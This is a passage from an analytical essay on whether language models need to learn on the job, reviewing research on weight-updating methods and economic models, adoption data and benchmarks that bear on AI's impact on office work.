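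Lampinen's best evidence is the way companies already make language models. A model goes through pretraining, fine-tuning and several kinds of reinforcement learning, on very different data. If each stage wiped out what the model had learned before, no chatbot would work. He adds that forgetting is often shallower than it looks. The early layers of a network may still contain what it needs for an old task, in which case retraining the last layers restores performance. He also argues that standard techniques considerably reduce loss of plasticity, in which earlier learning makes later learning harder.

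This is a good reason to doubt that forgetting is a fundamental barrier, but it doesn't show that weekly updates from one podcast would be safe. Engineers choose the order of the training stages, ease the change from one kind of data to the next, and test the model before anyone uses it. A system that learned from each client would need to do all this automatically for each one. Lampinen himself says that scale and pretraining have reduced forgetting without eliminating it.

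He thinks the real problem is transfer from one lesson to the next. A model can forget nothing and still take as long with its hundredth client as it did with its first.

### Four ways of changing the weights

#### Blocks that change at different speeds

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, compare the split between a language model's context and its fixed weights to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but can't form lasting new ones. Their remedy, developed at Google, is to add blocks of weights that update at intermediate speeds. For a block that updates every C tokens, a simplified version of the rule is

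θ_new = θ_old − (η₁e₁ + η₂e₂ + … + η_C e_C)

Here θ is the block's weights, each e is the correction computed from one token, and each η sets the size of that correction. The weights don't change between updates. A block that updates every 512 tokens adapts and forgets quickly, while one that updates less often retains more general information for longer. If a fast block loses something, the slower ones may still contain part of it.

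The researchers tested a design based on this idea, called Hope, by giving models material on two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, and asking for translations into English. An ordinary model that relied on in-context learning did reasonably well with one language at a time, but when it learned one after the other, it did little better than without the material. Hope with three extra levels of memory learned the languages in sequence and nearly matched the ordinary model's results for each language alone.

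This experiment also weakens the case for long context, because the ordinary model showed a kind of forgetting even though its weights did not change. Still, the Hope models were small, with at most 8 billion weights, and learning two languages is much less than learning a job. The paper says it has not solved catastrophic forgetting in general. On this account, a network of limited size has to compress what it learns, so it must forget some things to make room for others.

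#### Sleep

Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, add a period in which the model takes in little or no new information and works on what it has. It has two stages:

1. *Consolidation.* The model activates some unused weights in its slower blocks. It then trains this enlarged version of itself to reproduce what the smaller version learned in its faster blocks. The older weights can stay stable because the new ones provide the extra capacity.
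2. *Dreaming.* The model generates its own practice material and uses reinforcement learning to rehearse the new knowledge and improve its existing abilities, without human supervision.

For the podcast editor, consolidation would move the week's corrections out of temporary storage, and dreaming would have it practise on invented interviews. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues report that sleep helped with learning new facts, learning from a few examples, understanding long texts and learning tasks in sequence. Their benchmarks don't test months of work for an employer. The method also has two risks. A model that activates new weights every time it sleeps keeps getting bigger, and one that misunderstood the owner will invent interviews that confirm the misunderstanding.

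#### Self-distillation

On-policy self-distillation uses the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher has the whole session in its context, including the owner's corrections, and the student doesn't. The student attempts a task, and at each token the training procedure compares the probabilities that the two assign:

signal = ln( teacher's probability / student's probability )

Suppose the student comes to a pause after a personal question. It gives "cut" a probability of 0.7 and "keep" 0.3, while the teacher, which is given the corrections, assigns them 0.1 and 0.9. The signal for "cut" is ln(0.1/0.7), or about −1.9, and for "keep" it is ln(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. Training makes the student less likely to cut and more likely to keep, until it behaves like the teacher without being given the corrections.

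Patel sees two advantages of this method over RLVR. Nobody has to write a program that scores the edit, and the student gets feedback on every token instead of one score at the end. He also prefers it to training the model on a transcript of the session, because people don't get better at a job by memorising everything that happened at work. But once the student makes a mistake, the rest of its attempt builds on steps the teacher would never have taken, so the later feedback is less useful. He suggests that the teacher could rewrite the attempt from the mistake onwards.

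A bigger limitation is that the student can learn only what the teacher worked out in context. If the teacher took the owner's complaint to mean that she likes all pauses, self-distillation would make that error permanent. The early wrong beliefs in *Continual Learning Bench* suggest this would happen fairly often. Lampinen thinks the technique looks effective for moving skills from context into weights, but notes that no one can distil every context. Something would have to choose which sessions are worth learning from.

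#### A model that edits itself

The November 2026 experiment in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) used the 27-billion-weight version of Qwen3.5, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model received its own weights, its marked answers to practice math problems and a workspace for running code. It could run itself up to 20 times to compare the edited version with the original. The software blocked ordinary training, so the model had to choose each change by reasoning.

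In the main series of eight sessions, the model withdrew its edit in five and submitted one in the other three. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Smaller versions of the same model either made no edit or made random changes that broke them.

The best edit seems to have made the model less likely to get stuck, and probably taught it no new mathematics. It changed one setting by the same amount in every layer of a certain type, and afterwards fewer answers hit the length limit. The original model often got stuck, and on one problem it repeated a single sentence 549 times and never gave an answer. In another session, with a tighter length limit, 80.5% of the original model's answers were cut off, but 96% of those it finished were correct.

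Related work suggests the same. A report by The Rio Times's automated newsroom describes an MIT experiment in which GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. The same approach did not improve another small model that rarely repeated itself.

Fan and colleagues also damaged one block of weights in a copy of the model until the copy solved nothing, then asked the original to repair it. The model found the damaged matrix and brought the copy's accuracy back to 33%, compared with 58.5% before the damage. Its change to that matrix alone would have restored accuracy to 55%, so its other changes made the result worse.

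Finding one fault in billions of numbers is impressive. But an owner's taste in pauses isn't a fault with a single location, and the experiments give no evidence that a model could directly edit its own weights to store it. The results also come from one model family.

### Does the learning have to reach the weights?

Patel thinks it does. A context that grows with every session and every user would eventually become unmanageable, and he believes compression is part of what makes human learning useful. People forget most details of their work but keep intuitions that apply elsewhere. He also thinks companies are wasting their best data. By his estimate, 30% to 50% of a lab's computing power goes to running models for users, and almost none of that work improves the model, although it shows what people want and where the model fails. He compares today's models to a brilliant graduate student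 who has done endless case studies but never had an internship.

As he describes it, the companies are betting that context will be enough. If a model learns well within a session and sessions can last for months, it doesn't need to store what it learns in its weights. Patel's evidence against this was Dario Amodei's remark that models may do worse on contexts longer than those they trained on. If the training length is the cause, the obvious remedy is to train on longer contexts, which would be expensive but wouldn't require a new way of learning.

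Some of the disagreement is about whose experience the model should learn from. Long context has a good chance of being enough for learning one owner's taste, because six months of transcripts fit and the lessons are few and mostly easy to state. It isn't enough if the model is to become a better editor for everyone by learning from thousands of podcasts, because no window will hold all those sessions. The developer would have to compress them somehow, most obviously into the weights. Patel's argument is stronger for this shared learning than for a single client.

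Lampinen leaves open whether combining the existing methods would be enough. For example, a system could write notes, retrieve them when needed and later distil them into its weights. He suspects that the main obstacle is often the expense and difficulty of updating weights frequently, or differently for each user, rather than a flaw in the methods. The expense should fall, because the model size needed for a given level of performance keeps shrinking. He says it may also be necessary to remove the sharp boundary between context and weights, as *Nested Learning* does.

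A direct test would give two copies of a model the same job for a year. Both would have a long context and good notes, and one would also get regular weight updates. *Continual Learning Bench* accepts both kinds of system, but its first results cover only systems whose weights stay fixed.

Companies already sell long contexts, automatic summaries and stored notes, all of which leave the model's weights unchanged. Patel mentions leaked code for a "dreaming" feature in Claude Code, but he guesses that it will have the model write text files for itself. He knew of no released model that learned different things in its weights for different users, and Cursor Tab doesn't do this either. In November 2026, Fan and colleagues still described the normal practice as training a language model once, freezing its weights and deploying it.

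## Does economic impact depend on learning on the job?

Dwarkesh Patel thinks that models with frozen weights can't replace most office workers, however capable they are at release. Several AI researchers and commentators answered that employers could automate a lot of work without a model that learns from experience. The two sides disagree partly about how firms work and partly about how much the tasks left to humans would hold back everything else. A simple economic model can make the second question precise.

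### Patel's argument

The reasoning in Patel's essay of June 2025 has five steps:

1. Employees are valuable mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise. Raw intelligence matters less.
2. A language model does none of this from one session to the next, and rewriting its instructions adds little.
3. A model can therefore do many parts of a job fairly well but can't hold the job.
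4. More training data would leave the situation much the same.
5. So if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would have gone.

Patel had spent more than 100 hours building tools to rewrite his podcast transcripts, choose clips and help draft essays. These short, self-contained language tasks ought to suit a language model, but he rated the models five out of ten and still paid a person to do the transcripts.

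Experience with one podcast supports the first three steps only for similar work, and the argument gives no reason to choose 25% over 10% or 50%. Nobody can check the prediction directly either, because progress didn't stop. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, collects several reactions to the essay. In one, Matt Reardon accuses Patel of assuming that the work he knows best is harder than average to automate. Mowshowitz adds that Patel is exceptionally good at his job, and that most hours of office work depend much less on subtle preferences.

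Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with Patel that mass automation of office work was unlikely without further progress, but he doubted Patel's explanation. He thought models in mid-2025 failed at most useful tasks because they worked poorly on their own or got confused. At software engineering, they couldn't yet match a person given three hours. If Greenblatt was right, better models could remove much of the shortfall Patel saw, even if they learned nothing on the job.

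### Collecting data on every job

Trenton Bricken and Sholto Douglas, two researchers at Anthropic, had been much more optimistic on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Bricken said that even if AI progress stalled completely, he expected AI to take over white-collar work within five years, because data on each job is easy enough to collect and the work is valuable enough to justify collecting it. He thought this would hold even if developers had to teach the model each task separately. Douglas agreed that existing algorithms would be enough with enough of the right data.

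Douglas imagined pretraining a model on recordings of office workers' screens, then using reinforcement learning with rewards such as whether a website works and people like it. A model has to succeed occasionally before it can learn from a reward. Pretraining on a great deal of recorded office work would give it some chance of completing a long task; without that, it might never earn a reward.

The potential revenue is large. *You Better Mechanize* quotes an estimate that American workers earn about $18 trillion a year. The estimate comes from Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces for training AI. One per cent of those earnings is $180 billion, so a developer could spend billions on data for a common occupation and still make a profit. Patel and Douglas both invested in Mechanize, so they presumably agree that such training is worth paying for, but they disagree about how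 much of a job it can teach.

Recordings of 10,000 accountants would show how accountants chase unpaid invoices, and even how they get to know a new client, but not that one particular customer always pays late and takes offence at reminders. An employee learns that after starting the job, and a model would have to as well. Bricken answered that users often give models too little context, and that a model with the right tools could find what it needs. Douglas called it an open question whether notes and other text would be enough or developers would have to update the weights for each use. The five-year claim therefore depends partly on a question he had not settled.

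### Rebuilding the work around the model

Firms can reorganise around what models can do instead of putting them into jobs designed for people. Mowshowitz expects them to do this, which is one reason he expects a large impact even without continual learning. For example, an insurer whose claims staff rely on dozens of unwritten exceptions could write them down, standardise its forms and send unusual claims to a few experienced people. Much less of the work would then depend on what each employee had learned over the years.

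Employers also invest far more in people than Patel invested in his tools. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and several years of residency, which loses money without a subsidy. Mowshowitz points out that few companies would spend comparable sums on adapting a model when a better one will arrive in a few months. Firms had no reason to do this work in June 2025, but they would have one in the stall Patel imagines, because an adapted model would keep its value. This is a good objection to Patel's thought experiment. Mowshowitz says he could solve Patel's problems with a team and enough time, but he hasn't done so, and his confidence that the work would succeed is mostly a judgement.

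Specialised models are one way to make the investment. A developer could fine-tune a legal model in layers, as with the podcast editor, down to a single department of a large law firm. Fine-tuning a model for one small podcast might never repay the expense, but the economy could still change a great deal if specialisation worked in enough large industries. Most podcasts might also settle for a general editing model that was worse than Patel's editors but much cheaper.

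Patel has since conceded part of the point. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), he took AI companies' revenue as evidence of "enormous value" in training models on common tasks, even without human sample efficiency. He says the extent of that value depends on the job. Some jobs were predictable enough for older technology to automate, while others bring daily problems unlike anything in the training data. He puts software engineering in the second group and would bet that demand for human engineers will be higher in 2028 than in June 2026, largely because AI makes their work more productive.

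### When some tasks stay human

The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* describes an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times faster but doesn't speed up construction, the economy might only double in size, because more writing can't substitute for buildings. The economist William Baumol described this effect in the 1960s, in which sectors whose productivity doesn't improve take up a growing share of spending and limit overall growth.

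The same idea applies to tasks that need on-the-job learning. Number all the tasks in an economy from 0 to 1, and let xᵢ be the amount of task i that gets done. Total output is

Y = ( ∫ xᵢ^r di )^(1/r), with r = −1

With this value of r, output, Y, is 1 divided by the average of 1/xᵢ. At this value, tasks are poor substitutes, so a surplus in one makes up for only a small part of a shortage in another. At the start, each task has one worker and every xᵢ equals 1, so Y also equals 1.

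Suppose a share s of the tasks needs on-the-job learning. People keep doing those tasks, while AI does the rest at almost no cost. For the automated tasks, xᵢ becomes very large and 1/xᵢ falls to nearly zero. The result then depends on what the displaced workers do.

- *They don't find other work.* Each human task still has one worker, so the integral is s × 1 and Y = 1/s.
- *They move to the human tasks.* Each of these now has 1/s workers, so 1/xᵢ equals s. The integral is s × s, and Y = 1/s².

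If people still do half of all tasks, output doubles in the first case and quadruples in the second. If they still do a fifth, it grows to 5 or 25 times its original level. An economy that grows by 2% a year takes 35 years to double, so AI could have a very large impact even if half of all work still needed people who learn on the job. But reducing the human share from a half to a fifth would add more output than automating the first half.

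In this model, even automating Patel's 25% of office work would have a large effect. Suppose, for illustration, that office work makes up 60% of all work and AI takes over a quarter of it. Humans then do the other 85%, and output rises by 18% if the displaced workers stay idle or 38% if they all find other work. Patel offered 25% as an upper limit, and AI would not be free, so the real effect could be much smaller.

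Lost employment is also a poor measure of impact. If AI did half the tasks in every job, employers might keep all their staff and have them spend the whole day on the other half. Output would quadruple without anyone losing a job. Patel's bet on software engineers fits this case. If each engineer produced four times as much, customers would have to want more than four times as much software, or some engineers would lose their jobs.

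### The assumptions behind the numbers

The value of r matters most. For other negative values, output rises to s^(1/r) if displaced workers don't move and to s^((1−r)/r) if they do. Economists usually express r as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another.

| r | Elasticity | Output when half of tasks stay human (workers stay put / move) | Output when a fifth stay human (workers stay put / move) |
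|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.2 | 1.2 / 2.4 | 1.5 / 7.5 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 / 4 | 5 / 25 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 / 8 | 25 / 125 |

When the elasticity is 1 or more, output has no ceiling, even if a few tasks still need humans. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) also uses 0.5, but cites estimates ranging from below 1 to above 1. Nobody can therefore be very confident about how much the remaining human tasks would limit output.

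The model also assumes that AI is almost free. Suppose instead that chips and electricity are scarce enough that the economy gets only ten times as much of each automated task. If people still do a fifth of tasks and all workers move to those tasks, output grows 8.3-fold, rather than the 25-fold it would with almost free AI. If people still do half of tasks, output grows 3.3-fold rather than 4-fold. The cost of running AI therefore matters more as fewer tasks remain with people.

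Displaced workers probably would not be fully productive in their new tasks at once, since by assumption these are the tasks that people have to learn on the job. If newcomers are half as productive as existing workers, output triples instead of quadrupling when half the tasks remain for people, and grows 15-fold instead of 25-fold when a fifth remain. This loss should shrink as the newcomers gain experience.

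Finally, the share s can change. When the insurer writes down its exceptions, s falls even though the model has learned nothing. Good notes could also lower s. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that context and stored memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. If so, s covers only the work for which neither notes nor reorganisation is enough.

### Bottlenecks and everything else

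In the model above, every task is essential, but Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, divides work into two kinds. Output can't keep growing unless the economy does more *bottleneck* work or the value of that work rises without limit. *Supplementary* work can stay at a fixed level without holding back growth or becoming extremely expensive. His examples of bottlenecks include energy production, logistics, science and decision making. Supplementary work might include design, hospitality, customer support and judicial work, although he stresses that these examples are only illustrative.

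If most of the work that needs on-the-job learning is supplementary, it won't limit growth for long. An economy could become many times larger while people went on editing podcasts much as they do now. Such growth is harder to imagine if people are still needed to run companies, direct research and keep the power grid working, all of which seem to depend heavily on experience. So the share of tasks that need learning on the job may matter less than which tasks they are.

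Restrepo's formula for the amount of work done also helps to locate the disagreement about learning:

work done = human labour + compute / α

In Restrepo's model, α is the amount of compute needed to replace one unit of human work. He defines AGI as the point at which α is finite for all valuable work, so his definition depends only on what AI can do. If no existing method can replace an employee's experience, α is infinite for work that depends on that experience until someone invents a better way for AI to learn. If a developer could replace it by retraining a separate model for each client every night, using enormous amounts of compute, α would be finite but very high. A finite α only delays automation, because the economy eventually automates every bottleneck as long as compute keeps growing.

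The delay would matter a great deal to workers. In the simple task model, the tasks AI does become so cheap that nearly all income goes to the people doing the rest. But Restrepo finds that once AI can do all bottleneck work, wages can't exceed the cost of the compute that would replace the worker, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Total wages would still be at least as high as before AGI, provided that compute and human skill were the only scarce resources. Workers with a skill that AI couldn't yet replace would earn a premium in the meantime, but they would lose it suddenly if a breakthrough in continual learning made their last tasks automatable.

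### What economists' scenarios assume

In a paper from the Anthropic Institute, Korinek and colleagues set out three scenarios for the American economy up to 2030. AI raises GDP in 2030 by 1.6% in the modest scenario, 8.3% in the substantial one and 32% in the extreme one, compared with an economy without AI. The median answers in their survey of 10,980 American adults were close to the substantial scenario.

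In that scenario, AI affects 30% of the economy's labour tasks and firms use it 40% of the time, so AI is involved in 12% of the work. If AI did 12% of all tasks for almost nothing, the simple task model would predict that output would rise by 14% or 29%. The smaller figure of 8.3% partly reflects a more cautious assumption about cost, which is that each task done with AI is about 36% cheaper.

In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. GDP growth reaches 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. People would still do more than half of that work, so economic change this large doesn't require a machine that can learn every job. The scenario also leaves out rapid progress in robotics.

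These figures show what follows if AI takes over a given amount of work, and the economists don't assign probabilities to them. Their model has no separate factor for on-the-job learning. Someone who agreed with Patel would enter a small share of affected tasks, and someone who agreed with Mowshowitz a larger one. The model can calculate GDP from either share, but it provides no evidence for choosing between them.

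### Who checks the work?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect a different shortage, that of human checkers, to limit AI's impact. They argue that AI can take over any task whose results someone can measure, regardless of the task's prestige or the training it used to require, and that people will then struggle to check everything AI produces. They consider it irrelevant whether AI matches human intelligence, because machines and people are good at different things. They also expect retrieval and continual learning to loosen the limits of fixed training soon, which would make the shortage of checkers worse.

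Their claim can be added to the task model. Suppose that checking an automated task takes a fraction v of the time a person once needed to do it. If workers divide their time between checking and the remaining human tasks in the best way, output is

Y = 1 / ( s + (1 − s)√v )²

With no checking, this reduces to the earlier result of 1/s². If a fifth of tasks stay human and checking a task takes a tenth of the time it once took to do, output rises 4.9 times instead of 25 times. If a machine learned every remaining task, s would fall to zero, but output would rise only tenfold. On these assumptions, perfect on-the-job learning would about double output compared with having none.

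The value of v is invented, and it might change if models could learn. Employers check an employee of ten years less often than a new recruit, partly because the long-serving employee has learned what they want. They could come to trust a model in a similar way if it remembered every correction. Catalini and colleagues are less hopeful about having other AI systems do the checking, because both systems may miss the same errors. They also warn that competition could push firms to skip checks they can't afford. Measured output would then grow faster than reliable output.

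### How much of a worker's value comes from experience?

All these calculations depend on how much work needs on-the-job learning, which nobody has measured directly. Wages offer some indirect evidence, because employers presumably pay more for experience that makes a worker more productive. Robert Topel estimated in 1991 that ten years with the same employer raised a typical American man's wage by more than 25%. Joseph Altonji and Nicolas Williams re-examined the data in 2005 and put the figure at about 11%. The estimates differ because people tend to stay in jobs that suit them and pay well, so part of the higher pay that seems to come from staying isn't due to learning.

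For AI, it matters whether experience teaches an occupation or the workings of one employer. In 2009, Gueorgui Kambourov and Iourii Manovskii found that five years in the same occupation were associated with wages 12% to 20% higher. Once they accounted for time in the occupation, time with a particular employer made little difference to wages. A developer can collect knowledge of an occupation from many firms, as Bricken and Douglas proposed, but knowledge of one employer's customers and habits exists only at that employer. If wages are a fair guide, most of what people learn at work is the kind of knowledge a model could acquire before it starts the job.

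But wages may understate how much more useful workers become with experience. An employer has little reason to pay for knowledge that is worthless to any other firm, so pay can rise more slowly than output. Starting pay can also be an investment. Mowshowitz says that many employees don't make a profit for their employers for years, and that firms often hire with the fourth year in mind. Suppose a recruit earns $60,000 but produces work worth $30,000 in her first year and $80,000 in her fourth. Her pay might rise by only a few per cent, although experience has more than doubled her output. A model that started at her level but couldn't learn would still produce work worth $30,000 in its fourth year.

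Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found in 1993 that long-serving Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs at struggling firms suffered lasting earnings losses of about 25%. Part of the loss was probably the value of knowledge they could no longer use, and part came from losing unusually well-paid jobs. Korinek and colleagues leave out such losses by assuming that displaced workers immediately earn the full wage of their new occupation, so changing occupations could cost more than their scenarios suggest.

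A study of customer support shows more directly that a model can pass on experience it didn't gain itself. In the 2025 paper *Generative AI at Work*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 support agents at a software company that was introducing an AI assistant to suggest replies during customer conversations. The assistant's developer had trained it on earlier conversations, with particular attention to those of the best agents.

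Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. New and less skilled agents gained most, while the most experienced ones became slightly faster but gave slightly worse answers. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The assistant had acquired in training at least some of what people learn in their first six months on the job, and newcomers could use it much sooner. When the assistant went offline, agents who had used it kept some of their improvement, so they had learned from it too.

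This is good evidence against the idea that only someone who has done a job can supply what experience teaches. It is weaker evidence that a model could do the whole job, because the agents still handled the conversations and decided which suggestions to use. Customer support also produces a written record of thousands of similar problems and whether each was solved, which is close to ideal training material. The experienced agents gained little, which suggests that the assistant mostly passed on what they already knew.

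The assistant also depended on people who had learned the work slowly. When the company releases a new product, someone has to work out the first good answers to new problems. Catalini and colleagues warn of a "Missing Junior Loop", in which firms automate the routine work that used to turn beginners into experts and later have too few experts. In customer support, a small group of experts might be enough, because one solution can serve thousands of customers. That would be much harder in a business where every office has its own clients and unwritten rules.

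## What do revenue, adoption and studies of real work show?

If the lack of on-the-job learning is what limits AI's economic impact, we would expect employers to use AI heavily for repetitive tasks whose context is written down, and much less for other tasks. That gap in use should last until models can learn on the job. If firms are just slow to reorganise, the gap should close over time, even with existing models. If Ryan Greenblatt is right that models have mostly been too unreliable, the gap should shrink as models improve, whether or not they learn after release.

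### Revenue

AI companies usually describe their sales as a run rate, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. OpenAI's run rate passed $20 billion in 2025, according to its chief financial officer (Sherwood News, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, 2026). The latest figures are less certain. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI's was nearing $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, September 2026). Reuters, citing a single source, reported that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, August 2026).

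In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argued that AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude below the tens of trillions of dollars knowledge workers earn each year because models were nowhere near as capable as those workers. He overstated the gap. If wages are $30 trillion, revenue four orders of magnitude lower would be $3 billion, and OpenAI alone was already above $20 billion. If the latest reports are right, OpenAI and Anthropic together now take in about $135 billion a year, and the gap is about 220-fold.

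Patel also expected revenue from models to reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, after significant progress on continual learning. Revenue has come close to that range more than three years early, even though developers still normally freeze a model's weights at release. This is evidence against the idea that large revenue requires human-like learning.

But revenue is a poor measure of how much work AI does. A model that does $100 of work for $5 brings its developer only $5. Customers' spending can also rise much faster than their output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports on a software company where monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while code changes per developer rose only 1.7-fold. Part of the new spending replaced an older tool, whose cost the figures leave out.

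### Adoption and profit

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Until late 2025 it asked about AI "in producing goods or services", and about 10% of firms said yes. When it changed the question to cover any business function, the figure rose to about 18%. Much of that increase came from the wording, because a bakery that used a chatbot to write a job advertisement could now answer yes. The share of firms answering yes to the new question then rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026).

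The survey counts a firm that used AI once the same as one that uses it all day, so it doesn't measure how much each firm uses AI. Software developers use AI much more than the average firm does. In a 2026 Stack Overflow survey cited by He and colleagues, over 70% of developers reported using it every day.

In *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the consulting firm McKinsey found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on earnings before interest and taxes stayed at 37%. Slow reorganisation could explain this, since firms pay for new systems before they benefit from them. Another possible explanation is that agents lack local knowledge, which keeps them from ever being very useful. Profit can also understate real gains, because if every insurer handles claims more cheaply, competition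 may lead them to pass the savings on to customers. And because the 37% is a share of firms, it would stay the same even if the effect on those firms doubled.

Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025 comes closer to testing the prediction about written context. Among businesses that had built Claude into their own software, about 44% of traffic was for computer and mathematical tasks. Customers gave the model longer inputs for more complex tasks, and Anthropic suggested that firms with scattered or unwritten information would struggle to use AI for sophisticated work. This fits the learning view, but programming's automatic tests and enthusiastic early users could also explain its large share, and the data come from one vendor and are more than a year old.

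### Tests that supply the context

Slow adoption doesn't affect the results of benchmarks of professional work, because no firm has to change anything before the model starts. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to turn their own work into 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet. Other professionals then compared the model's product with the human one without being told which was which.

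Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in October 2025, won or tied 47.6% of the time on a subset of 220 tasks. OpenAI, which runs the benchmark, reported 70.9% for its own GPT-5.2 that December.

GDPval gives the model the full context of a task in the prompt. It leaves out work that needs extensive tacit knowledge, a firm's own software or communication with other people. Patel's December essay gives an example of such work. A biologist told him that she has to judge whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one, and the answer depends on how her laboratory prepares its slides. A GDPval task would have to explain the laboratory's methods in the prompt, whereas a new employee would learn them on the job.

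Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much the supplied context matters by cutting the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context. This partly supports Patel, but the paper gives no figure for people working from the same short prompts, and a person who was unsure could normally ask.

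*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 larger projects, mostly collected from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, video animation and product design. On average, a project took the freelancer 29 hours and cost $633. The agent gets the client's brief and the input files, which the original freelancer supplied to ensure that nothing necessary was missing. Evaluators then decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as being at least as good as the freelancer's. The index excludes projects that need interaction with people, and work such as search-engine optimisation, whose success takes time to assess.

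| Date | Best agent's share of projects completed |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |
| 10 November 2026 | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2) |

The July figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November figure from *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), by the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. The second-best model in November completed only 21.3%, so the latest jump depends on a single model.

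In October 2025, the best agent failed 97.5% of the Remote Labor Index's projects, even though it had all the necessary information and no firm had to reorganise. Missing on-the-job learning and slow diffusion therefore can't explain those failures. The models were not good enough at the work, as Greenblatt had argued. The large difference between GDPval and Remote Labor Index results that month also supports this, because both benchmarks supplied the context, but the Remote Labor Index's projects were longer and more often involved work such as 3D models and video.

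The best score then rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, though no model kept learning each client's work in its weights. Better software around the models accounts for some of the rise. The Center for AI Safety gave the newer models up to 24 hours per project, a computer with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised drafts until it approved them. The center also found that success did not fall on projects that take a person longer. Long projects are therefore not necessarily harder for AI, at least when the brief is complete. Completing a 100-hour project from such a brief is still very different from spending that time learning how a particular client likes to work.

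In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on both tests to correlate with real usefulness. But they think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession. Demand may also grow elsewhere as AI takes over some projects. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related freelance projects had larger budgets and more hours, though both companies have an interest in that result.

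Even where a model succeeds, someone usually has to check its work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the expected time for a professional who tries the model once and redoes the task if the result isn't good enough:

time = M + R + (1 − w)H

M is the model's working time, R the time to review its output, w the probability that the output is better than the human one, and H the time a professional takes to do the task alone. For GPT-5, M was about 4.5 minutes, R 109 minutes, w 0.39 and H 404 minutes. The total time is about 360 minutes, so a model that works 90 times as fast as a person makes the whole task only 1.12 times as fast. If the model never failed, the task would be 3.6 times as fast, and a professional would still spend 109 minutes on review. The comparison slightly understates the speedup because it leaves out the time supervisors spend checking people's work.

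### What happened when programmers used AI

The company that He and colleagues studied sells business software and puts no limit on its engineers' spending on AI tools. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that colleagues normally review before merging. Using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI. The comparison group was colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months.

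By April 2026, the average active developer at the company studied by He and colleagues was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. In their main estimate, which removes the effect of anything that affected the whole company in a given month, they attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI. Two alternative methods gave average adoption effects of only 14% and 18%, and neither was significant at the usual 5% level.

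Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and doubled only after about nine months. This delay is consistent with slow diffusion, but better models also came out during those months. The study couldn't separate the effects of particular releases, and an invented release date in August 2025 seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones.

Comparing developers within the same month partly avoids this problem, because they could all use the same models. Those who had used AI more still showed larger gains. This doesn't prove that practice caused the gains, since busy developers may use AI more. If practice did cause them, the developers learned on the job to work better with models that did not learn from them.

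The difference between old and new code gives some support to the learning view. AI raised output by 44% in repositories the company had created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. The core of the product dates from 2012, and some of the reasons for its design may be known only to long-serving engineers. But the newer repositories also use more modern technology, which may be better represented in the models' training data, and the study can't separate these explanations.

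Review became the bottleneck, as the company's developers produced 3.1 times as many pull requests in total with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automatic AI review rose from 19% to 84%. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not against slower damage to the code.

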